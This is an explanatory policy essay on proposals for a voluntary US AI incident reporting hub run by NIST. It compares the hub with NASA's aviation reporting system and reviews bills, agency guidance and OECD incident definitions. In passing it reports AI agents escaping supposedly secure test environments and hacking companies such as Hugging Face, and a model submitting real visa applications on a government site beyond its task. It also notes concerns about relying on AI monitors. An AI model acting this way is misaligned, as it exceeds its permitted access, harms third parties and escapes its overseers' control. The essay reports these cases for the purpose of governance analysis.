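# A voluntary AI incident reporting system run by a standards body

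## The proposal for a voluntary AI incident hub

An incident reporting system collects accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, so that others can learn from them. The US government runs such systems for aviation and for medical devices. In June 2024 it had no adequate system for artificial intelligence, and *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Congress create a national AI Incident Reporting Hub. Reporting would be voluntary and open to companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public. *Message Incoming* called for a federal agency to run the Hub, most likely the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and does not regulate. Congress has not created the Hub, so any account of how it would work has to rely on two policy memos, a handful of bills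 and comparisons with other industries.

Suppose a developer discovers before release that its new model has a security hole or an unexpected dangerous capability, or that outsiders can manipulate it. The developer can publish the finding, tell the government in confidence, or fix the fault and say nothing. Croxton and colleagues asked which it would do, and where a whistleblower would go. Publishing may reveal the flaw to attackers, while silence leaves other developers to find the same problem on their own. A confidential report avoids both risks, but in 2024 a developer had no obvious office to send it to.

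In summer 2026, news broke that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). One of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the breach exposed a gap: Congress had passed no law on what counts as an incident or how to report one, state laws did not cover what had happened, and the industry had no formal process of its own.

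### What the two memos propose

The 2024 memo came out of a call for legislative ideas by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation. The federation picked fifteen memos for publication, according to *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists’ AI Legislation Policy Sprint* (Robusto, 2024). David Robusto was a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit. Some months later, his *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* restated the plan for ARI with a longer list of expected users.

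Almost anyone could submit a report. Robusto adds whistleblowers and people harmed by AI systems to the original list of reporters. These additions matter because reporters know different things and face different risks. A developer can describe a model's internals, while a tenant rejected by a screening algorithm knows only about the refusal, though many refusals together can reveal a pattern. Robusto cites a screening company that agreed to pay more than $2 million and change its system after it was accused of discriminating against Black and Hispanic applicants. An employee who reports against the employer's wishes may know as much as the company does but could be fired for reporting, so both memos ask for legal protection against retaliation.

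The range of events that can be reported is just as broad. Both memos use definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses, events that came close to becoming incidents, would presumably count as hazards. The memos' examples include image searches that show too few women chief executives, trading agents that crash a market, and models that help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

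The Hub would offer tiered access to its reports. Only government agencies could see sensitive specifications of an AI system, and the public would get some of the data, often in less detail. Croxton and colleagues added a tier for contributors, who might get data earlier or more completely than other outsiders. A company that refused to share its report with fellow contributors would lose that access, but one that let the Hub circulate a redacted version without its name would keep it. This incentive to contribute is weakest at the start, when the database holds little data. The memo also sets no minimum for what a contribution must contain, so a company could perhaps gain access to its rivals' reports by submitting a trivial one of its own.

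Contributors could also choose to reveal their identity only to Hub staff. The memos call this anonymity, but it is closer to what other fields call confidential reporting, because staff know who sent the report and can contact them with questions. An anonymous report hides the sender's identity even from staff. Neither memo describes a fully anonymous channel, although both recommend a form that requires "as little as possible", which might allow anonymous reports.

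Hub staff could follow up on credible threats and share their information with the leadership of the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense, among others. Croxton and colleagues also expected staff to pass relevant incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. The last two bring cases against companies, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of confidentiality. They wanted steps to minimise retribution against organisations that came forward, but treated whistleblower cases separately, presumably because a company reported by its own employee has not come forward itself. They did not specify the steps or describe any power to compel answers from a reporter who stops replying.

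The memo estimates that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. A footnote bases the low end on the initial funding of the AI Safety Institute, NIST's AI centre at the time. It bases the high end on the 2024 funding for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a mandatory programme that has to write regulations. That programme received $73.9 million, about three times the memo's upper figure. The memo's figure is presumably lower because a voluntary hub writes no rules, but the memo shows no calculation, so the range is a rough guess at scale.

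Robusto argued for creating the Hub by statute, rather than having NIST open it without Congress, because a statute would give reporters confidence that the Hub will last and could include strict guarantees of cybersecurity and confidentiality. Congress would have to approve the funding either way.

### Voluntary and mandatory, incident and vulnerability

Under a mandatory system, the law sets who must report, what they must report and by when, and penalises those who fail to do so. For example, a 2026 bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Secretary, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* gives the penalty as up to $2 million per violation, with each further day a separate offence. A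 mandatory system can obtain reports that companies would rather not make, but only of the kinds the law lists. The Hub would be voluntary, so nobody would break the law by not reporting. It could accept nearly any kind of report from nearly anyone, but it would have to persuade them to submit one.

Some advocates would combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quoted Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, who would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and leave near misses and operational failures to voluntary reporting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in the same article that sweeping requirements would burden developers without producing much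 useful information, and that reports could expose them to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a company that took part and made improvements would have documented evidence of due diligence. Both could be right, since the same records that help a company that fixed a problem would hurt one that read the warning and did nothing.

Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, has pointed out that in cybersecurity, when organisations hide a breach, only the attackers know about it. This is an argument for mandatory reporting, because a voluntary hub cannot fully prevent organisations from hiding incidents.

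Reporting an incident also differs from disclosing a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has, while an incident is an event that has happened. Computer security has well-established systems for handling vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which CISA funds, catalogues publicly known flaws, and NIST experts analyse them in the National Vulnerability Database.

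AI fits poorly into the existing system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities. Warner and Tillis, in *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, cite NIST's view that AI systems are more opaque than ordinary software, that their behaviour is harder to reproduce, and that their failures are harder to predict. Some AI harms involve no security weakness at all. A screening model that discriminates may be accurately reproducing patterns in its training data, and a model that gives good advice on growing a pathogen is, in a narrow sense, working correctly. Neither has a bug that could be given a catalogue number. Croxton and colleagues saw the CVE list as one source of data for the Hub, because the list contains no analysis of incidents and the National Vulnerability Database applies only traditional cybersecurity metrics.

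### The databases that already exist

Two public collections already track AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a project of the nongovernmental Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms, and its incident numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026. Its front page that month illustrates the kinds of sources it uses. One entry relied on an Australian broadcaster's story about an AI scribe that wrote a false claim of drug use into a patient's medical record. Another relied on a district attorney's press release about a police officer who used licence-plate readers to track a woman. A third, dated 16 September 2026, relied on a local television report from October 2022 about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used the same kind of system to follow his estranged wife.

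The OECD's monitor relies on AI to process the news. OECD's *US Air Force Awards Contracts for Semi-Autonomous Combat Aircraft Fleet* (2026), a typical entry, covers a purchase of around 1,000 aircraft. It has a summary tagged "AI generated", followed by an explanation of why the monitor labels the event an incident or hazard. Bloomberg Government cited the OECD's figures for a rise of almost 50% in AI incidents between April and October 2025. An increase in either failures or the number of journalists writing about AI would produce such a rise.

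Croxton and colleagues accepted that both collections help hold developers to account in public, but objected that the material comes mostly from the media, which probably report a small fraction of incidents. They also objected that the OECD monitor lacked a proper taxonomy, meaning an agreed set of categories for sorting incidents by cause, system, harm and severity, and that the AI Incident Database applied its two borrowed taxonomies only at an aggregated level. Each collection also lasts only as long as its host supports it.

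The "small fraction" claim is plausible, but the memo offers no estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could count unreported incidents. A better argument is that some kinds of incident are much less likely to reach the press. A reporter can find a patient whose record is wrong, but will learn that an unreleased model did alarmingly well on a biological weapons test only if the developer publishes the result or somebody leaks it. A government would most want a confidential channel for cases like the second. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, also wants government figures. He told Bloomberg Government that customers trust aviation far more because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile.

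### The bills in Congress

On 1 May 2024, before the first Hub memo appeared, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill for a system similar to the Hub. U.S. Congress' *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have given NIST one year to build a voluntary database for publicly tracking AI safety and security incidents. It defined a safety incident as an event that increases the risk that an AI system will cause physical or psychological harm or endanger life, health, property or the environment. A security incident was one that increases the risk that a third party can extract information about a system or manipulate it. Neither definition required actual harm.

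Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could have reported confirmed or suspected incidents. NIST would have grouped reports of the same event under one identifier and decided whether the risk was material enough to include the incident. It would have given priority to incidents involving critical infrastructure, potentially catastrophic harm or widely used systems.

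The bill and the Hub differ on secrecy. The Senate bill's database was for public tracking, and under its confidentiality rule NIST would leave out the name of "any affected party" that did not consent to being named. The text does not make clear whether a developer reporting on its own model counts as an affected party, and a company's decision to report would depend largely on the answer. The bill also contained no privileged access for contributors and no protection for whistleblowers. It was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists no later action. A House companion followed on 20 September 2024, and AGORA's *Secure A.I. Act* (2024) lists it as defunct.

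A more modest bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, got further. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it that same September day with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. AGORA's text of the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) directs NIST to include AI vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database as far as practicable. For incidents, it only directs NIST to convene interested parties to consider a voluntary reporting process, weigh its usefulness and cost, and report to Congress within three years. One clause denies NIST any new enforcement authority.

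The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that the work would take three employees and $3 million over five years. That averages $600,000 a year to study a reporting system, compared with the memo's minimum of $10 million to run one.

SIIA, the software industry's trade association, praised Ross's bill, and ARI supported both it and the Secure AI Act. The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 25 September 2024, and Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) quoted Obernolte promising to fight for floor time. Legilist's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no action after the committee vote, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

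The proposal returned twice in the next Congress. In April 2026, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, included it in a package of more than 20 bipartisan AI bills (Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, *Ross Bill Included in Bipartisan Proposal to Advance American Leadership in AI*). On 18 June, Ross, Beyer and Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, introduced a successor that used different terms, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The House Science Committee voted unanimously to send it to the full House.

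The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would require NIST to develop infrastructure for voluntary reports, including a national database that a university or research institution could maintain. This is a real advance on the 2024 proposal, but the database would hold AI flaws, which the text defines as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone meant harm or suffered it. For incidents, the bill keeps the 2024 approach of convening people and reporting in three years. A developer could therefore log the fact that users can talk its model out of a safeguard, but a case in which someone did so and got hurt would have no guaranteed place in a federal database. The text also doesn't guarantee confidentiality and includes only an instruction to consider policies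 and norms on disclosure.

The White House has started building its own reporting channel. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that a new task force had assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system through which AI laboratories would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. This approach differs sharply from the memos' proposal for a system run by a standards body that does not regulate. Satya Thallam, who co-wrote the 2024 memo with three others, still sees a role for Congress. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blamed the recent testing failures on faulty test environments,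 which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and argued that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime.

### The path of a report

Suppose an engineer finds in testing that an unreleased model gives usable help with a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed, so under the memos' definitions this is a hazard, and the Hub would accept a report of it, but someone has to decide to send one. If the company is reporting, its lawyers will want to know whether the report could be used in a lawsuit. They may also ask about a safe harbour, which is relief from a penalty or liability for those who report under stated conditions. An engineer acting alone will worry about losing their job.

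Reporters would state on the form whether the problem arose by itself or through deliberate misuse, and what harm it had caused or could cause. Most other fields would be optional. The report would then go to NIST, whose staff would judge whether the threat was credible and ask the reporter follow-up questions.

From that point the company depends on what the government may do with the file. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions, so a promise of secrecy needs a legal basis. A use limit, meaning a legal rule on what the government may do with a report, could stop an agency from using the company's own report to penalise it. The company's lawyers would also consider whom the officials answer to. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at NIST's present AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards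 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Staff would next share the report with the departments that deal with biological threats, and perhaps with an enforcement agency. They would also prepare a version for fellow contributors, leaving out details that could reveal whose model it was. This is hard when only a few companies build models that powerful. Finally, they would classify the case with similar ones in a taxonomy. With enough similar cases, NIST could write guidance on how to test for the capability before release.

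## Who receives the reports

The main argument for putting the Hub at NIST is that people are more candid with an agency that cannot punish them. Advocates draw it largely from aviation, where pilots, controllers and mechanics have reported their own mistakes to NASA for fifty years. NASA shares what it learns but does not regulate airlines or pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates them and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates.

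### How NASA handles aviation reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

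The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, then decided that NASA should receive the reports instead. In a circular quoted in NASA's history of the system, the FAA explained that having NASA receive and process the raw data would protect reporters' anonymity and so bring in more information. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes a statement that the FAA recognised its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

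Anyone involved in aviation can send in a report, online or by post. Two analysts screen each one within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, decide which reports describe an urgent hazard and which deserve fuller study. They combine reports of the same event into one record. They may also phone a reporter to clarify something, because the identification strip at the top of the form includes the reporter's name and address.

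After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and deletes its own copy of the identifying details on it. Analysts also remove anything else that identifies the reporter, code the record using NASA's taxonomy and add it to a public database. NASA then destroys the original report. Only the reports that analysts select go through this full process, but NASA keeps a broad category for every report it receives.

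When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to whoever has the authority to fix it. NASA cannot order the fix itself. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would mistake closed pavement for an active taxiway. In response to another alert that year, the FAA promised to correct a chart.

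In return for the report, the FAA offers a waiver. It may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will impose no fine and suspend no certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

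The returned strip is that proof. A separate rule bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, again except for accidents and crimes. The waiver therefore helps even a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers another way, such as from a radar record.

With the same exceptions, a Hub would protect an AI developer that reported a near miss, but perhaps not one whose model had already caused serious harm, which is when its lawyers would most want protection.

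ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. By April 2026, NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, and the total had passed 2.3 million. February 2026 was quieter, with 8,846 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of these, and controllers sent 266. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts since 1976, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Much of the system's value must therefore come from the accumulated record, which researchers and regulators can search for patterns. For example, ASRS reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

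NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify or validate the reports. People choose what to send, so a rise in reports of a fault could mean that the fault has become more common or just that people are more willing to mention it. Once NASA has returned the strip, analysts can no longer call the reporter with new questions. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

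### Does a neutral host bring in more reports?

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at whether aviation's arrangement is typical. They reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, chosen for their robust reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used the literature on those industries and on AI governance to derive seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ. They then selected particular systems, sorted them by those dimensions and looked for common practices.

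This method is good for finding out what designers have tried but weaker for finding out what works, because the sample leaves out industries where reporting never took hold, and most of the evidence on results comes from other people's studies of single systems. The table lists the seven dimensions alongside the Hub's design as described in the two memos.

| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim's framework | The Hub as proposed |
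|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability for harm | Mainly learning, with some referrals to enforcers |
| Who submits and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Almost anyone submits, and NIST probably receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm events | Everything from hazards to harm |
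| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential on request |
| Action after a report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with agencies and contributors, partial publication |

The Hub would pursue both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim found that few systems do, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to an office that fines it for them. The Hub would also accept both safety and rights incidents, which most systems don't, so people could report a dangerous model or a discriminatory one on the same form.

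Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run the mandatory systems and also receive most reports from the public, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run non-punitive systems for companies and their employees. They suggest that such an agency might learn more than a regulator, because reporters may trust an agency that can't punish them and because a regulator may prefer not to collect reports that make its own oversight look bad. But they also cite evidence that products become safer when members of the public can report to a regulator, especially one that can act on the reports. For example, someone wrongly turned down for a flat by a screening algorithm wants the decision changed, but NIST could only record the complaint.

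This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of who receives the reports. ASRS combines a neutral recipient with confidentiality and a waiver of penalties, so we can't tell from the number of reports which of these persuades pilots to file them. The FAA believed that its own role would discourage reporting, and it was in a good position to know, but its belief wasn't based on a measurement.

The Federal Railroad Administration modeled its Confidential Close Call Reporting System on ASRS and also had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 US railroads took part, by the count Wei and Heim cite, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. The railroads had the same neutral host as the airlines, so a neutral host alone isn't enough to bring companies in.

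Regulators sometimes receive many reports too. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's own systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. These collisions are rarely anyone's fault, which presumably makes people more willing to report them. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, some in partnership with labour unions. One of these, the Aviation Safety Action Program, sends reports to ASRS electronically, so some of NASA's total came through a programme that the regulator helps to run.

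People plausibly report more candidly to a non-regulator, but the host's neutrality is only part of the reason. They fear the consequences of reporting, and a neutral host is one way to make a promise about those consequences believable. In aviation, NASA collects the reports, and the promise is strong because the FAA, which imposes the penalties, agreed to waive them. NIST could collect AI reports as NASA does, but it has no penalties to waive. The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could all still act against a company that reported, unless a statute or an agreement restrained them.

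Wei and Heim add other reasons to doubt that the aviation model would transfer. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models. The harms are spread over many industries, and the AI workforce has almost no unions to help run a programme. A relationship as close as the FAA's with the airlines could also raise fears that the companies had captured the agency. Most ASRS reports come from individuals protecting their own careers, whereas the Hub's most valuable reports would come from corporations, whose lawyers have more risks to consider.

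### NIST's record as a host

NIST already has a role in AI incidents, though not the one the memos proposed. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan put NIST in charge of working with industry to include AI in incident response standards, as Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, told a May workshop of more than 400 people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November, lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work. The standards role suits NIST well because it is good at getting engineers from rival companies to agree on a document, but receiving incident reports requires other skills.

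NIST's closest experience of handling incoming reports is the National Vulnerability Database, and its recent record there is poor. In February 2024, NIST sharply cut back the analysis it adds to newly catalogued software flaws, such as severity scores and lists of affected products, and unanalysed entries piled up. It hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September, but missed the date. In March 2025, NIST said it was again working at about its earlier pace, but that the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen 32% during 2024. The following month it began deferring work on entries from before 2018. In April 2026 it went further and said it would concentrate on flaws that attackers already exploit and on the software that matters most to the government.

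The episode shows what happens when an agency with a fairly fixed staff promises to examine everything outsiders send. It is not evidence that people distrust NIST, since they kept submitting flaws throughout. The Hub would face the same problem, and its reports would be harder to assess because AI failures are harder to reproduce than software flaws. A report of a chatbot encouraging a delusion may take days to assess. NASA handles its volume by screening every report and fully analysing only a selection. A Hub at NIST would have to do the same from the start, and tell reporters so.

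The Hub would also need at least as much money as NIST's whole AI centre started with, by the 2024 memo's estimate, and expertise may be harder to obtain than money. According to NASA, ASRS analysts have more than 600 years of aviation experience between them. A retired captain can see at once what is missing from a pilot's report. Few people have comparable experience of training the most capable AI models, and many of them work for the companies that would send the reports.

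Political direction is a more serious worry than it was in 2024, because CAISSI's officials have reportedly been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The terminology has changed too, though that is trivial in itself. Raunak and Cihon's slides in May were about "AI" incidents, but by November NIST was describing the same workshop as one on "SI", for super intelligence. A company deciding whether to confide in NIST might still wonder how long NIST's staff could keep a promise if the White House intervened, and only a statute could properly settle that.

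Some reports would be too dangerous to keep in an ordinary government database. If a developer described exactly how its model helped with a pathogen, the Hub would need cleared staff and secure systems to hold the details, or a quick way to hand them to an agency that had both. NIST's recent work with the National Security Agency (NSA) suggests that such a handover is feasible. But it would weaken the case for NIST as a neutral recipient, since the most sensitive reports would end up with a defence agency anyway.

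### The alternatives

CISA, the cybersecurity agency, has a practical advantage over NIST because it already takes incident reports from companies. In November it revised its form to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to handle first (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). It has also rehearsed for AI incidents. In the second exercise described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents.

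But CISA specialises in security, and practising for an attack on an AI system does little to prepare it for a report that a hiring model rejects older applicants. CISA is also about to become more like a regulator. Poireault (2026) reported in *US* in September that the mandatory reporting rules for critical infrastructure were expected to move forward soon, though key details remained uncertain. Once CISA administers those rules, its relationship with infrastructure companies will be rather like the FAA's with pilots. It could still keep a voluntary AI channel apart from its compulsory one, as the FAA does with its employee programmes, but it would have to persuade companies that the two were truly separate.

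The NSA, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, would be the easiest place to send secret information. Its Super Intelligence Security Center already works on AI, and the agency may well be the best-informed reader in government for a report about stolen model weights or a newly discovered hacking capability. But it would be a bad place to send reports in general. An academic, a civil rights group or a worried employee would probably hesitate to write to an intelligence agency, and the NSA has no obvious use for a report about housing discrimination.

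An independent board would serve a different purpose. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot regulate. Wei and Heim say companies cooperate with it because it lacks that power, is insulated from politics and lets outside parties join investigations, which gives those parties access to the information. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, shows why somebody might want an equivalent for AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited in scope, and they left important questions unanswered.

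A board of this kind could find out what happened in an incident, which neither ASRS nor the proposed Hub is designed to do, but it could not investigate thousands of reports a month. Aviation has both kinds of body, and they complement each other. The investigators of the Flight 514 disaster discovered the unreported near miss that led to ASRS. For AI, Congress would have to create the board, whereas NIST and CISA already exist.

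Developers could also share incidents among themselves. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, meant for learning and prevention, while reporting is a formal notification to a government body. The slides also cover sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. Engineers in such a group understand each other's systems, and members may tell one another things they would not put in a report to the government. But an employee gains little from reporting their employer to a body it belongs to, and outsiders learn only what the members decide to release.

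Different agencies could also handle different kinds of reports. Wei and Heim point to the National Response Center, run by the US Coast Guard, which accepts reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then routes each to the agency responsible. An AI version could give the public one place to report while sending discrimination complaints to agencies that can act on them and weapons-related reports to people with security clearances. NIST could then keep the job that suits it best, learning from developers' accounts of hazards and near misses. The evidence for NIST as host is much stronger for that narrower job than for the whole range of reports in the two memos. The drawback is that every referral weakens the promise that reports go to an agency without enforcement powers.

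### The Key Practices of October 2026

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) asked developers to notify the government of incidents. It contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its own announcement, NSA (2026) urged every organisation using the technology to adopt them.

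Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance followed the summer's escapes from test environments, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had reported. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. If that is roughly right, companies have not noticed most of their incidents and so cannot report them. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models under test. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone and recommend independent outside auditors.

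Most of the ten practices concern preparation and control. Developers should limit what an agent can reach, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, build ways to stop it quickly and rehearse for incidents. They should also open their own channels for reports from outsiders. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, while 10% told a government agency. If the Hub relied on the public to write to NIST, it would probably miss most of the problems users see.

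The last three practices cover reporting. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, such as a company whose systems an agent has entered. Practice 9 is to notify the government, and practice 10 is to share information publicly. Under these practices, the developer deals with each audience itself. Under the memos' plan, it would send one report, and Hub staff would decide which version each audience could see. Victims may not think NIST's practices are enough. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves them dangerously exposed.

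A case disclosed the same month shows how such reporting can work without a Hub. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and that the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself told the government, and then the public. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House responded by demanding immediate disclosure from all developers, which is very different from the response ASRS teaches pilots to expect.

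The Key Practices create part of the Hub. Three federal agencies, including the one envisaged in the memos, now ask companies to tell the government about dangerous behaviour that they may not be legally required to report. Their definitions include near misses and control failures that affected nobody outside the company.

The agencies' guidance has a much narrower scope, though. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A model that gives usable help with a biological weapon when a tester asks for it has followed its instructions, so one of the Hub's central examples appears to fall outside the definition. So does a screening model that discriminates while doing the job its owner gave it. The guidance also addresses organisations, and has no open invitation to outsiders like the Hub's.

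Voluntary guidance cannot change the law either, so it cannot exempt a report from a public records request, forbid another agency to use it, or waive a penalty. Those promises make ASRS more than a place to send reports. Guidance also does not give developers a shared database where they could learn about each other's near misses.

It is unclear whether NIST will be the main recipient. Hoefer notes that the White House task force had assigned Emil Michael to build its own reporting channel the day before the agencies published the practices. If notifications go to Michael's department, NIST will have helped write the instructions for a channel it does not run. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

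## What counts as a reportable incident

Croxton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that there was no universally agreed definition of an AI incident, and Wei and Heim still found no consensus a year later. The OECD definitions that the Hub would adopt start from harm, while the federal guidance of October 2026 starts from control of the AI system.

### The OECD definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call something an AI incident if it is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

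- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

Experts and officials discussed the wording for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's summary, *Name it to tame it*. Elham Tabassi of NIST was one of the expert group's co-chairs.

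"Circumstance" and "series of events" cover lasting conditions and small harms that add up, such as a score that causes tenants to be turned away for years. "Development" covers harm done before release. The OECD paper's example is a developer that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so an AI system can work as designed and still be part of an incident. The founder of the AI Incident Database avoided the word "accident" for the same reason. McGregor (2026) told NIST's May workshop, in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, that the word excludes intentional harm. "Indirectly" covers cases in which a person acts on the system's output.

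The four harms are broad. Perset and Aranda put psychological harm under health, financial loss under property, and misinformation and damage to a person's reputation under rights. But harm must actually have occurred, so a fake video call that fools nobody is not an incident. The image search that shows too few women chief executives, one of the 2024 memo's examples, may not be an incident either, unless the results violate somebody's rights.

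An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses are hazards, and so are features of a system's design, training or operating context that could cause harm later. The definition sets no minimum probability, which makes it the loosest part of the Hub's scope. Almost any capable model could plausibly contribute to some harm on the list, so Hub staff would have to interpret "plausibly" somewhat narrowly.

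The OECD paper also has a category for serious incidents, such as deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and another for disasters that may overwhelm a community's ability to cope. The two Hub memos set no severity threshold, but staff could use these categories to decide which reports to read first.

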